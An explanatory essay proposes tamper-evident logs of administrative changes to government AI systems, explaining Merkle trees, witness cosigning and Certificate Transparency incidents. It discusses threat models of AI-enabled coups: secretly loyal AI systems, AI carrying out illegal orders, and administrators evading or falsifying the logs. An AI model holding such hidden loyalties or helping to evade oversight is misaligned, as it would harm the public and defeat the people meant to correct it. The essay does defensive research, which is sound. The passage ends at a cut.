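# Tamper-evident logs of administrative changes to government AI systems

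## Who can change a government AI system, and what a record could do

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets other people detect whether an entry has been altered or deleted. Browser makers already require such logs for the certificates that identify websites. A log for government AI would record administrative changes, which are acts by someone with privileged access that alter what a deployed AI system does, such as rewriting its instructions, replacing its model or switching off its monitoring. Whoever can make these changes can redirect part of the state's work without passing a law or persuading any civil servants. With a sound log, courts, legislators or the public could find out who made a change and when, even if the people responsible tried to hide it.

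The most serious use of that access would be usurpation, in which outsiders, insiders or the sitting leadership take or keep state power in violation of the constitution.

### Why usurpers have needed other people

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. On this account, a coup depends mostly on what soldiers expect each other to do. They don't want to shoot each other, and they want to be on the winning side. So the plotters take the radio station, announce that the army is with them and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think.

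Depending on people also limits what plotters can do. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A president who wants to prosecute opponents also needs civilian officials to pull the files and draft the charges, and they can stall, leak or resign. An AI system doing the same work would not do these things unless someone had designed it to.

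Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned this worry into a threat model in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which names three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly puts one leader's orders first. In their military example, developers who aren't plotting anything train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which prevails, and when the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that made it. Each generation of the company's AI could pass the loyalty on to the next until a compromised system reaches the army. The third is exclusive access, which doesn't require any AI in government, only that a few people have far better AI than everyone else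 for designing weapons, hacking and political strategy.

All three factors depend on AI much more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the first two also depend on governments and armies using it widely. They have at least begun to use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says US national security agencies use them for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. How far AI will replace officials and soldiers is still uncertain.

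A log of changes would help most against a singular loyalty that someone installs in a live system by rewriting its instructions. If a developer trains the loyalty in before delivery, the log could record only the delivery. Exclusive access may involve no change to any government system, although giving one person an unmonitored account is a change of permissions and could be logged.

Davidson also says in the AXRP interview that he thinks a plotter could win if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% fell back on inaction in a constitutional crisis. The changes worth watching therefore include instructions to stand by during emergencies, which look harmless, even prudent, but could matter as much as instructions to obey.

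### Six kinds of administrative change

The easiest part to change is the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. For example, a justice ministry's AI assistant might review detention orders with an instruction in its prompt to flag any order that lacks a judge's signature. Deleting that instruction takes seconds and no engineering skill, and it affects every later review. The agency's administrator or the contractor that built the application usually has this access. Where the developer hosts the service, its staff may be able to add instructions too.

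A deeper change is to alter the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by further training on chosen examples. A contractor could, for example, fine-tune a legal assistant on memos that always find emergency powers lawful. Replacement swaps the whole model. In early 2026, after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the US State Department switched its in-house chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document reported in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The chatbot kept its name, but its information now stopped at May 2024, while the earlier version had used data from June 2025.

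The question of who can alter a model's weights became part of a court fight. Trump's order followed Anthropic's refusal to drop two contractual limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), then warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it for operations.

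A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the department in September 2026, ruling under a different statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

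The two courts reached opposite verdicts, but they are fairly close on the mechanics. The developer has influence when the system is replaced. After that, whoever runs the deployment can alter the system, and that is increasingly the government itself. The legal article *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Defense Department needs contractual rights to modify its AI systems, sometimes without the original contractor. A log kept only by the developer would therefore miss most of what happens after delivery, while a log kept only by the agency would miss the training.

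A third way to change a system is to change its tools and data access. Models increasingly act through tools, which let them search a database, send a message or file a form. If an administrator connects an assistant for immigration enquiries to a police database of vehicle locations, the agency has a surveillance system without anyone changing the prompt or the weights. This normally requires both the agency's administrator and whoever controls the database, with a contractor making the connection.

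Decision thresholds are easy to overlook. Suppose a fraud model gives every tax return a score from 0 to 1, and inspectors open a file on anything above 0.8. If 2% of returns score above 0.8 and 10% score above 0.6, lowering the threshold to 0.6 means five times as many inspections. Lowering it only for charities that fund the opposition would single them out for extra inspections. The contractor that maintains the software often makes threshold changes at an official's request, in a settings file that few other people open.

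Permissions determine who may use or administer a system, and they can change very fast. On 27 February 2026, the day of Trump's order, the government's personnel office told staff it had already blocked access to Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also lists firewall blocks at Homeland Security and a suspension at Veterans Affairs by 3 March. Those agencies were dropping a supplier, but the same controls could leave one office with a capable AI and lock out the inspectors who oversee it. An agency's account administrators usually control these permissions, though the cloud provider controls the infrastructure the accounts depend on.

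The last kind of change is to the logging settings themselves. Someone who can exempt one account from recording, or cut the retention period from a year to a day, can make the other five changes without leaving a lasting record. Forethought expects that company chiefs could demand unmonitored access to powerful models on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and that heads of state could obtain special access by citing national security. In an ordinary agency, the administrator whose actions are logged often controls the logging settings too.

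Recording administrative changes is different from recording everyday use. The military version of Claude has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score and stores it, but this use record would not show that an administrator had rewritten the system prompt the night before. Use records do catch things a change log cannot. When the robots in Forethought's example carry out an illegal order, no administrator has changed anything, because the flaw was there from the start. But a use log for a large agency might run to millions of entries full of private or classified material, while a change log might gain a few entries a day, each made before the decisions it affects. A change log would also record someone turning off the use log, since that is itself an administrative change.

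### Why an ordinary audit log proves little

Most large computer systems keep an audit log, a dated list of who did what. Suppose one row records that an administrator replaced the system prompt at 02:14 on Tuesday. If that administrator can also edit the log, she can delete the row or put a colleague's name on it, and the remaining rows will look normal. An auditor who checks the log later will see only the edited version.

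Sending a copy of the log to a second server under a different administrator gives real protection against a rogue technician, but less against a minister who can give orders to both administrators. The log's value against usurpation by the leadership depends on whether anyone outside the chain of command holds evidence that the leadership cannot revise.

Two standard tools make such evidence easy to produce. One is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file or text. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint. So an agency could hash its system prompt on Monday and give the string to a court. If the prompt in use on Friday gives a different string, somebody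 has changed it, though nobody can tell from the string alone what changed or whether the change was bad.

The method also works for model weights, and Forethought suggests fingerprinting them immediately after training. But comparing fingerprints can't reveal a secret loyalty inserted before the first one was taken, because the compromised model will always match it.

A digital signature ties a text to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. If our administrator signs the line "prompt replaced, new hash 185f8db3..., Tuesday 02:14", anyone with her public key can confirm that someone holding the private key approved exactly that line. If even one character changes, the check fails. No one without her private key can forge her signature, and she will have difficulty denying that she signed. But she can still delete the whole line or sign a replacement with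 a false time, so signatures can't show that the log is complete. To check that, outsiders need to have a fingerprint of the whole log before anyone has a reason to tamper with it.

### From entry to action

A log that nobody can secretly rewrite will not stop a usurper by itself. Someone must record the change, and the entry must reach people the usurper does not control. One of them has to notice it among the routine updates and understand what the change does. Others have to believe it, and a body with real power has to act before the usurper has secured control.

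Cryptography mostly protects entries that already exist. If an administrator makes a change without logging it, there is no broken fingerprint to find. Secrecy also makes it harder to publish the log. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, that much of the relevant activity is classified, and that legislatures often lack both access and staff. How easily people can understand a logged change depends heavily on what kind of change it is. Any careful reader can follow an edit to a prompt in plain English, but a new set of weights appears in the log as one string replacing another, and even people who can run the model may not find a loyalty that its makers hid well.

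The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it can be to convince others of who can change an AI system. Michael's memo of 2 March relied largely on the claim that the company still had access to its models after deployment. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no visibility into them and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government had backed away from the claim by the time of the California ruling on 27 August. For months, the question of who could change a military AI system had rested on conflicting statements from the two sides of a lawsuit.

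Court action was also slow. The president had announced the ban in a social media post, so there was no detection lag (the time between a change taking effect and someone outside noticing it). The California court still took six months to rule that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, and a coup can be over in far less time.

If each of the six links (entered, published, noticed, understood, believed, acted on in time) held with 80% probability, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time, or 53% if each link held with 90% probability. These probabilities are invented, and the links are not independent, since a usurper who controls the agency can weaken several at once. Still, in the 80% case, perfecting one link so that no entry could ever be altered or omitted would raise the overall probability only to about 33%.

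A log might also do some good even if its entries never lead to any action. Today a human administrator often has to make the change, and she may refuse if it will be logged under her name and she cannot remove the entry later. That would be a modest version of the check that reluctant soldiers and clerks have long provided. A government loses this check if it hands the administrator's job to AI systems.

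## How a public log is built so that its keeper cannot rewrite it

The best-developed tamper-evident logs are those of Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to tell the real google.com from an impostor. Google engineers developed the logs partly in response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government's online services.

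According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on the attack (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. One certificate from that day covered all of Google's sites. In August someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

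DigiNotar's staff found 128 rogue certificates in a routine check on 19 July. They revoked those and about 200 more over the next eight days, and believed they had contained the intrusion. They did not promptly tell customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, an assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this as its first complaint. The staff also missed the Google certificate, which was discovered in late August because an Iranian user saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google forum. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of valid certificates for a few sites, including Google's. Visitors to most other sites would have seen no warning. The certificate was publicly exposed 49 days after the intruder made it, and DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 of those days.

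Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that the Google certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's own records. Most of the log files were on servers the intruder controlled, and one weak password gave access to every certificate server. Investigators counted 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more. Prins at first found no trace of deleted log entries on the server that issued government certificates. A year later, Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder had compromised that server too, and that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing.

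So the government certificates had to be replaced, although nobody had shown that any of them were false. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2014) reports that in the meantime Dutch people could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

Laurie, one of the Google engineers behind the logs, notes that browsers trust several hundred certificate companies, any of which can issue a certificate for any website. Google therefore could not protect itself by choosing a careful supplier. If every certificate had to appear in a public log, Google could search the log for certificates it had never ordered. The log would then be an obvious target, so its design has to work even if the people running it are dishonest.

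### Eight entries and one fingerprint

Suppose a justice ministry's log holds eight administrative changes, numbered 1 to 8, and entry 3 records that someone deleted the instruction to flag unsigned detention orders. The ministry could hash the whole file and give the fingerprint to a court. But then the court would need the whole file to check any one entry, and the other seven might be secret. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, gets around this by hashing in stages:

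1. Hash each entry separately. This gives eight hashes, A to H.
2. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair. This gives AB, CD, EF and GH.
3. Do the same with those four, which gives ABCD and EFGH.
4. Join the last two and hash them. The result is the root.

```
                    root
              /              \
         ABCD                  EFGH
        /    \                /    \
      AB      CD            EF      GH
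     /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D        E    F  G    H
    1    2  3    4        5    6  7    8
```

With SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long however large the log gets. If someone alters one character of entry 3, the hashes C, CD, ABCD and the root change, while the other eleven stay the same. The log operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed summary is called a tree head, and anyone who keeps a copy can use it to show whether the operator later changed those entries.

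*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the current text of the standard. It puts a byte with value 0 in front of each entry and a byte with value 1 in front of each joined pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these markers, a dishonest operator could present the joined hashes A and B as a single entry and get the same root from a different list.

### Two short proofs

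Suppose the court holds the tree head, and the ministry hands over entry 6 as evidence in a case. To show that the entry was in the log, the ministry adds an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The court hashes entry 6 to get F. It joins E and F to get EF, joins EF with GH to get EFGH, and joins ABCD with EFGH to get a root. If this root matches the one in the tree head, entry 6 was in the log, in exactly this wording, when the operator signed the tree head. The court cannot read the other seven entries from the proof, though it could test a guess at entry 5 by hashing the guess and comparing the result with E.

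A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the operator signed a tree head on Monday, when the log had six entries, and another on Tuesday, when it had eight. Monday's root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The operator now supplies ABCD, EF and GH, and the court does two calculations:

- Hashing ABCD with EF must give Monday's root.
- Hashing EF with GH gives EFGH, and hashing ABCD with EFGH must give Tuesday's root.

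If both match, Tuesday's log begins with Monday's six entries, in the same order and wording. If someone had removed the entry about detention orders on Monday night, Tuesday's tree would have a different value where ABCD used to be. To pass the check, the operator would need a value that gives Monday's root in one calculation and the doctored root in the other, which would require two different inputs with the same hash.

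The proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of eight entries needs 3 hashes, one of 1,024 needs 10, and one of a million needs about 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, roughly the size of a hundred words of plain text. A consistency proof for a million entries takes at most 21 hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to record what AI agents do on a personal computer, and reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is the expected 14 hashes.

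Hash chaining is much older than Certificate Transparency. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service in which each stamp would include a hash of the one before, so that nobody could insert a backdated document later. Their company, Surety, later printed a summary hash in the New York Times every week. To rewrite its records unnoticed, the company would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries all over the world.

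A chain is slow to check because the checker may have to follow every link. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how to use a tree instead when the log's operator might be lying. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype could prove that an event was present with 3 kilobytes of data, where a chain might need 800 megabytes. It could also record 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so a ministry that makes a few changes a day would not be limited by computing power.

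All of this works only if someone outside has kept Monday's tree head. A person with full control of the machine can stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and build a new, internally consistent tree. Zhang says that the system in *Right to History* does not defend against this.

### Who watches, and how long they wait

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing." In Certificate Transparency, monitors do much of this work. They download every new entry, rebuild the tree to check that it matches the signed root, and look for certificates that should not exist. The log operator does not judge whether a certificate is proper, but an organization such as Google or a bank can watch for certificates issued in its own name.

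Monitors can only do this if the log stays small enough to read. Laurie notes that a log too large for anyone to watch is useless, which is why certificate logs accept only certificates from companies that browsers recognise. Such a filter wouldn't help much against a ministry that floods its own log. The ministry could hide one serious change among ten thousand small, genuine edits, and every proof would still be valid.

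An entry may appear in a certificate log some time after the operator accepts it. Google's engineers first wanted each certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, but the issuing company would then have had to wait until the log's copies in different places agreed on a new tree, which could take hours or even days when networks failed. The companies found this unacceptable, so the operator instead returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. If the operator breaks the promise, whoever holds it has signed evidence of the fault.

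Under this compromise, a certificate works as soon as it carries the promises that browsers require, but monitors cannot see it until it enters the tree. The operator may also hand out a tree head that is as old as the merge delay allows. Laurie and colleagues therefore put the longest time a rogue certificate can be in use but unavailable for inspection at twice the merge delay, or two days if the delay is 24 hours.

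A ministry that edits a prompt now and then does not need speed, so it could wait for the full inclusion proof before putting the change into effect. Laurie also mentions a slower arrangement, in which the operator returns proof that monitors have seen the entry and had time to act on it. Certificate companies would never have accepted this arrangement, but it may be the better model for government AI, at least for changes that are not urgent security fixes.

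Browsers refuse certificates that are missing from the logs they trust, according to *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Certificate companies therefore submit their certificates to those logs. Chrome introduced the rule in stages, beginning with one class of certificates in 2015. Browser makers also decide which logs to trust. The network operator IPng Networks had to apply for a place on Chrome's and Safari's approved lists, and got one in October 2025.

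Laurie suggested that each certificate should appear in at least two logs, and in five if it was valid for more than 39 months. An attacker would then have to corrupt the issuing company and every log it used. Under such a rule, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's fake Google certificate unless it appeared in the logs. If it did appear, Google could have seen it within about two days, provided somebody there was checking the logs.

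### Two versions of the same log

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the contractor that runs the ministry's AI assistant accepts only logged changes. The operator shows the contractor a log in which entry 3 deletes the instruction about detention orders, and shows the court one in which entry 3 fixes a spelling mistake. Both logs have valid inclusion proofs and grow consistently, so the court and the contractor will discover the trick only if they compare tree heads.

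In 2014 Laurie wrote that Certificate Transparency introduced no new party that people had to trust. He was more guarded in the standard he later wrote with Messeri and Stradling, where they say that split views make it necessary "to treat each log as a trusted third party" until someone solves the problem. The later position is sounder, because the two proofs can show that one sequence of tree heads is consistent but not that it is the only sequence.

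Laurie's own remedy was gossip, in which browsers and websites would swap tree heads whenever they connected, so that someone would eventually notice conflicting versions of the log. The standard does not define how gossip should work. Gossip also detects conflicting versions only after they have been shown, and a government that controls someone's internet connection can keep that person from ever seeing the other version.

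In 2016 Ewa Syta and colleagues proposed a stricter remedy called witness cosigning, in which outside parties sign each tree head before anyone relies on it. When the operator sends a new tree head, the witness checks a proof that it is consistent with the last one the witness approved, then signs it. If the operator later sends a tree head from a conflicting version of the log, no valid consistency proof exists and an honest witness refuses to sign. This takes little work, because the specification *tlog witness* requires a witness to keep only the latest tree head for each log.

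One witness could be corrupt, so users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum. If there are n witnesses and each tree head needs k signatures, two conflicting tree heads need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, at least three must sign both, so an operator who has corrupted only two cannot get both versions approved.

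A higher quorum makes cheating harder, but it also makes the log easier to stall:

| Signatures needed, out of 7 | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses that can be absent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

### Witnesses in operation

Witnesses already exist for software logs. The developers of Sigsum, a log for digital signatures, built a variant of witness cosigning into their design because they did not want a single point of trust, according to *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM.

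The largest deployment described in Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* consists of 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which custodians keep in different places. The devices are less independent than they may appear, because one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Transparency.dev, a community site for people who build such logs, calls for more independent operators.

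A few witnesses already exist. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists one for testing and one for staging, the trial stage before full service. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, run by the developers of the log software Sunlight, who warn that it has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that its alarms don't reach anyone's pager. In spring 2026 the Google team was still preparing its production witness, according to Transparency.dev. The software works, but a government log would need operators who promise to keep their witnesses running and who answer to different people.

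### Who could be a witness against a government

A witness sees hashes rather than entries, so even a foreign body could witness a classified log and learn only how often it grows. This considerably widens the choice of witnesses.

Courts can act on what they find, but leaders planning to seize power may already have packed them. Opposition parties have the strongest motive to refuse to sign a false tree head, but they might also withhold signatures just to cause trouble. Universities have the technical staff, though many depend on state money. Foreign bodies, such as another country's audit office, are the hardest to coerce, but a government may not want them to have any power over its records.

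Suppose the seven witnesses are two courts, two opposition parties, a university and two foreign bodies, with a quorum of five. A government that controls both courts and can threaten the university has the three double signatures it needs. Raising the quorum to six would force it to corrupt both parties as well, but would also let the two parties freeze the log by refusing to sign. If changes need a quorum to take effect, the parties could delay an urgent security fix. If not, the ministry can carry on without the log and blame the witnesses.

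If the leadership is willing to send police to seize signing keys, it can reach every domestic witness, so the log needs witnesses abroad. With seven witnesses, a quorum of five would require five abroad, and a quorum of six would require three. A quorum of seven would require only one, but any single absence would stop the log. Raiding four institutions in one night would be hard to hide. The leadership could more quietly change the list of witnesses that the ministry's software accepts, so courts and monitors need to keep their own copies of that list.

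### Omissions and false entries

Witnesses don't help detect a change that someone makes but never enters in the log, because the tree heads they sign are still consistent. The claim in Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log* that such a log "makes it impossible for a malicious insider to cover their tracks" is therefore true only of changes that were entered.

Browsers deal with omissions from a log by refusing certificates that are not in it. An ordinary AI server has no such rule and runs whatever prompt its administrator gives it, although Apple's private AI cloud withholds user data from unlogged software. Without such a rule, an inspector has to hash the prompt in use on the system itself and compare the result with the latest log entry. An administrator who expects the inspection can restore the logged prompt beforehand.

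Preventing the keeper from rewriting a log does not prevent false entries. In *AIREP*, a proposed format for signed records of AI decisions, Abak (2026) acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a false report, and that a witness's signature does not make it true. The administrator could log the new prompt's correct hash but falsely describe the change as "spelling corrected". A monitor could catch this by reading the old and new prompts, but not from their hashes alone.

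Google can easily recognise a false certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered. Monitors of government AI systems would find this advantage hard to reproduce. A person in detention does not know what the justice ministry's prompt should contain, and a monitor acting for detainees would have to judge whether each change was lawful.

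## What public certificate logs have caught, and how late

On 14 September 2015, at about 19:20 GMT, Symantec's certificate brand Thawte issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not ordered. A pre-certificate is a near-final version that the issuing company sends to the logs before it produces the certificate. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported that Google found the entry in two public logs, one of its own and one run by the certificate company DigiCert. Google announced the find on 18 September. Symantec said it had learned of the problem "on Wednesday", which was 16 September, according to Help Net Security's *Symantec fires employees who issued rogue Google certificates* (2015). The pre-certificate was therefore detected within four days, and probably within two.

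That was faster than the 49 days in the DigiNotar case. But the pre-certificate was valid for only one day, so it may have expired before anyone noticed. Google had no reason to think its users were at risk, since Symantec had made the pre-certificate during an internal test.

Google could find the entry because it was for an "extended validation" certificate, a class with stricter identity checks and the first that Chrome required to be logged. Symantec could have made an ordinary certificate for google.com without logging it.

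Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates covering five organisations without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work." Symantec audited itself again and on 12 October, a few weeks after its first report, announced another 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

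The logs contained only part of this. As Sleevi noted, logging ordinary certificates would have shown much more of the problem and might have exposed it sooner. But Google found enough evidence in the logs to show that Symantec's first account was incomplete, and Symantec had to investigate again.

### Why Symantec had to answer

Anyone can set up a certificate company, as Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, told iTnews in *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. But a browser or operating system accepts certificates only from companies on a list called a root store. If a browser drops a company from the list, its users start seeing security warnings on sites that use the company's certificates, and the sites' owners have to buy certificates elsewhere.

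Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, and said that Chrome might otherwise show warnings. It also demanded an explanation for each failure and an outside security audit. In 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the log-monitoring firm SSLMate, found that Symantec had issued over 100 more certificates without proper checks, including some for example.com. According to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, the resulting investigation led all major platforms to stop trusting Symantec. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert the same year.

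Chrome withdrew its trust in Symantec gradually, whereas browsers had dropped the much smaller DigiNotar almost immediately. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues counted 61 million valid certificates in July 2017. About 4.7 million of them carried the name of Symantec or GeoTrust, which Symantec owned. Cutting all of those off at once would have disrupted many websites, which probably made a quick punishment unattractive.

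The obligation to log also comes from the browsers. The Baseline Requirements, the rulebook that certificate companies and browser makers share, still do not mention it, as Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*. Chrome extended its rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019). Companies that sell website certificates have little choice but to log them, because Chrome and Safari, which together have over 90% of the browser market, accept only certificates that appear in several logs (*How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, 2024).

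In the Symantec case, Google owned the domain, ran one of the logs, read the entry and could punish Symantec through its browser. A government AI log is unlikely to have a reader with that much power. A court might find an unlawful change in a ministry's log, but it would depend on the ministry or the police to carry out its ruling.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The Croatian certificate company Fina issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that runs a free service there. Millions of devices use the service to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 could impersonate the service and read or alter those lookups if they also had a position on the network between a user and Cloudflare.

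Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) dates the first of these certificates to 18 February 2024 and the last to 26 August 2025. All of them were in public logs. On 1 September 2025, someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's reporting programme, on 2 and 3 September, but Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. They began to investigate only after Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) described three of the certificates on a public Mozilla mailing list on 3 September.

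The detection lag for the first certificate was 561 days if measured to the Hacker News post, or 563 days if measured to the start of Cloudflare's investigation. The lag was shorter for later certificates. The oldest one still valid when the story became public had been usable, and possibly in use, for about 100 days.

Fina had apparently noticed some of its own mistakes. According to Cloudflare's timeline, Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them and another four after several weeks, all before anyone outside Fina raised the matter. On 6 November 2024 it revoked three within five minutes, but it issued six more after that date. Fina said that employees had typed in the wrong address during internal tests, and that it had kept control of the private keys and destroyed them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate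 its service, but it could not verify what had happened to the keys.

Cloudflare should have been well placed to catch this. It runs certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates for their domains. Its own explanation is "We failed three times":

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not built good enough filters, and its staff could not review by hand all the certificates issued for the company's many names.
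- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

The second and third failures would probably affect a large government too. A single ministry could have someone read every entry, but a national monitor covering hundreds of agencies would need filters, and whoever wrote them would decide which changes a person sees.

The root stores of Microsoft and an EU trust service provider included Fina by default. Google's Chrome and Android, Apple's systems and Mozilla's Firefox did not. This limited the danger, but it left the browser makers who had punished Symantec with no power over Fina. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't check the logs, so certificates for those services could have worked without being logged. For this reason, Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

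Cloudflare contacted Fina and Microsoft within an hour and a half of Zhang's message. Microsoft told Cloudflare that evening that it was blocking the certificates, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning. Others on the mailing list soon found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and some for names containing spaces. Anyone who searched for Fina could have found the evidence earlier.

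### The interception of jabber.ru

Jabber.ru is the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open system for chat messages. Its administrators had moved it to servers in Germany because they feared surveillance in Russia. In October 2023 the administrator received a warning about an expired certificate but found none on the server. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* explains that the expired certificate appeared on only one of the network ports that users connected through. Someone was intercepting those connections between the users and the server and had forgotten to renew the certificate.

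The interceptor could decrypt messages and act from a user's account without knowing the password. According to *The Record*, ValdikSS, a pseudonymous researcher who helped investigate, believed the interception might have lasted from 18 April to 19 October 2023. The investigators could confirm 90 days of it.

The certificates came from Let's Encrypt, a free and largely automated certificate company. *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on the company's forum, describes how this was possible. Let's Encrypt checks only whether an applicant controls the domain at that moment, for example by controlling the server at its address. Someone who can redirect traffic inside the hosting company's network can pass this check. Let's Encrypt could therefore have issued the certificates without breaking any rule, and they were technically genuine.

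Ristic writes that Let's Encrypt has always logged its certificates, and the rogue ones were in the logs. If the first rogue certificate was issued when the suspected interception began, it had been public since about 19 April, allowing a day for the log to publish it, and went undetected for about six months (184 days at most). If only the confirmed interception counts, the detection lag was around 90 days.

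The logs recorded the unauthorized certificates, but nobody was checking them on behalf of jabber.ru. An administrator who compared the log entries with the certificates he had ordered could have discovered the problem in the first week. Instead, the interceptor exposed the interception by failing to renew a certificate. It might otherwise have gone on much longer.

Nobody has proved who was behind it. ValdikSS believed that the authorities had forced the hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, to set up a lawful wiretap. The investigators had found no sign of a break-in on the servers, and traffic was being redirected inside the hosting networks. ValdikSS thought it possible but much less likely that criminals had broken into both companies' internal networks. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also considers German state involvement likely, but raises the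 possibility that the companies complied voluntarily with a request. Hetzner, Linode and Germany's domestic intelligence agency had not answered *The Record*'s questions by the time it published its report. It is also unknown whose messages the interceptor wanted and what legal authority, if any, it had.

Even a lawful wiretap would be useful evidence about logs, because it would mean a state acting in secret had left a public entry it could not remove. But the state might have been able to avoid leaving one, because chat programs like those jabber.ru's users had did not check whether a certificate was in the logs. An unlogged certificate from a cooperative company would have worked just as well on those programs, though Chrome and Safari would have rejected it.

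### Who reads the logs

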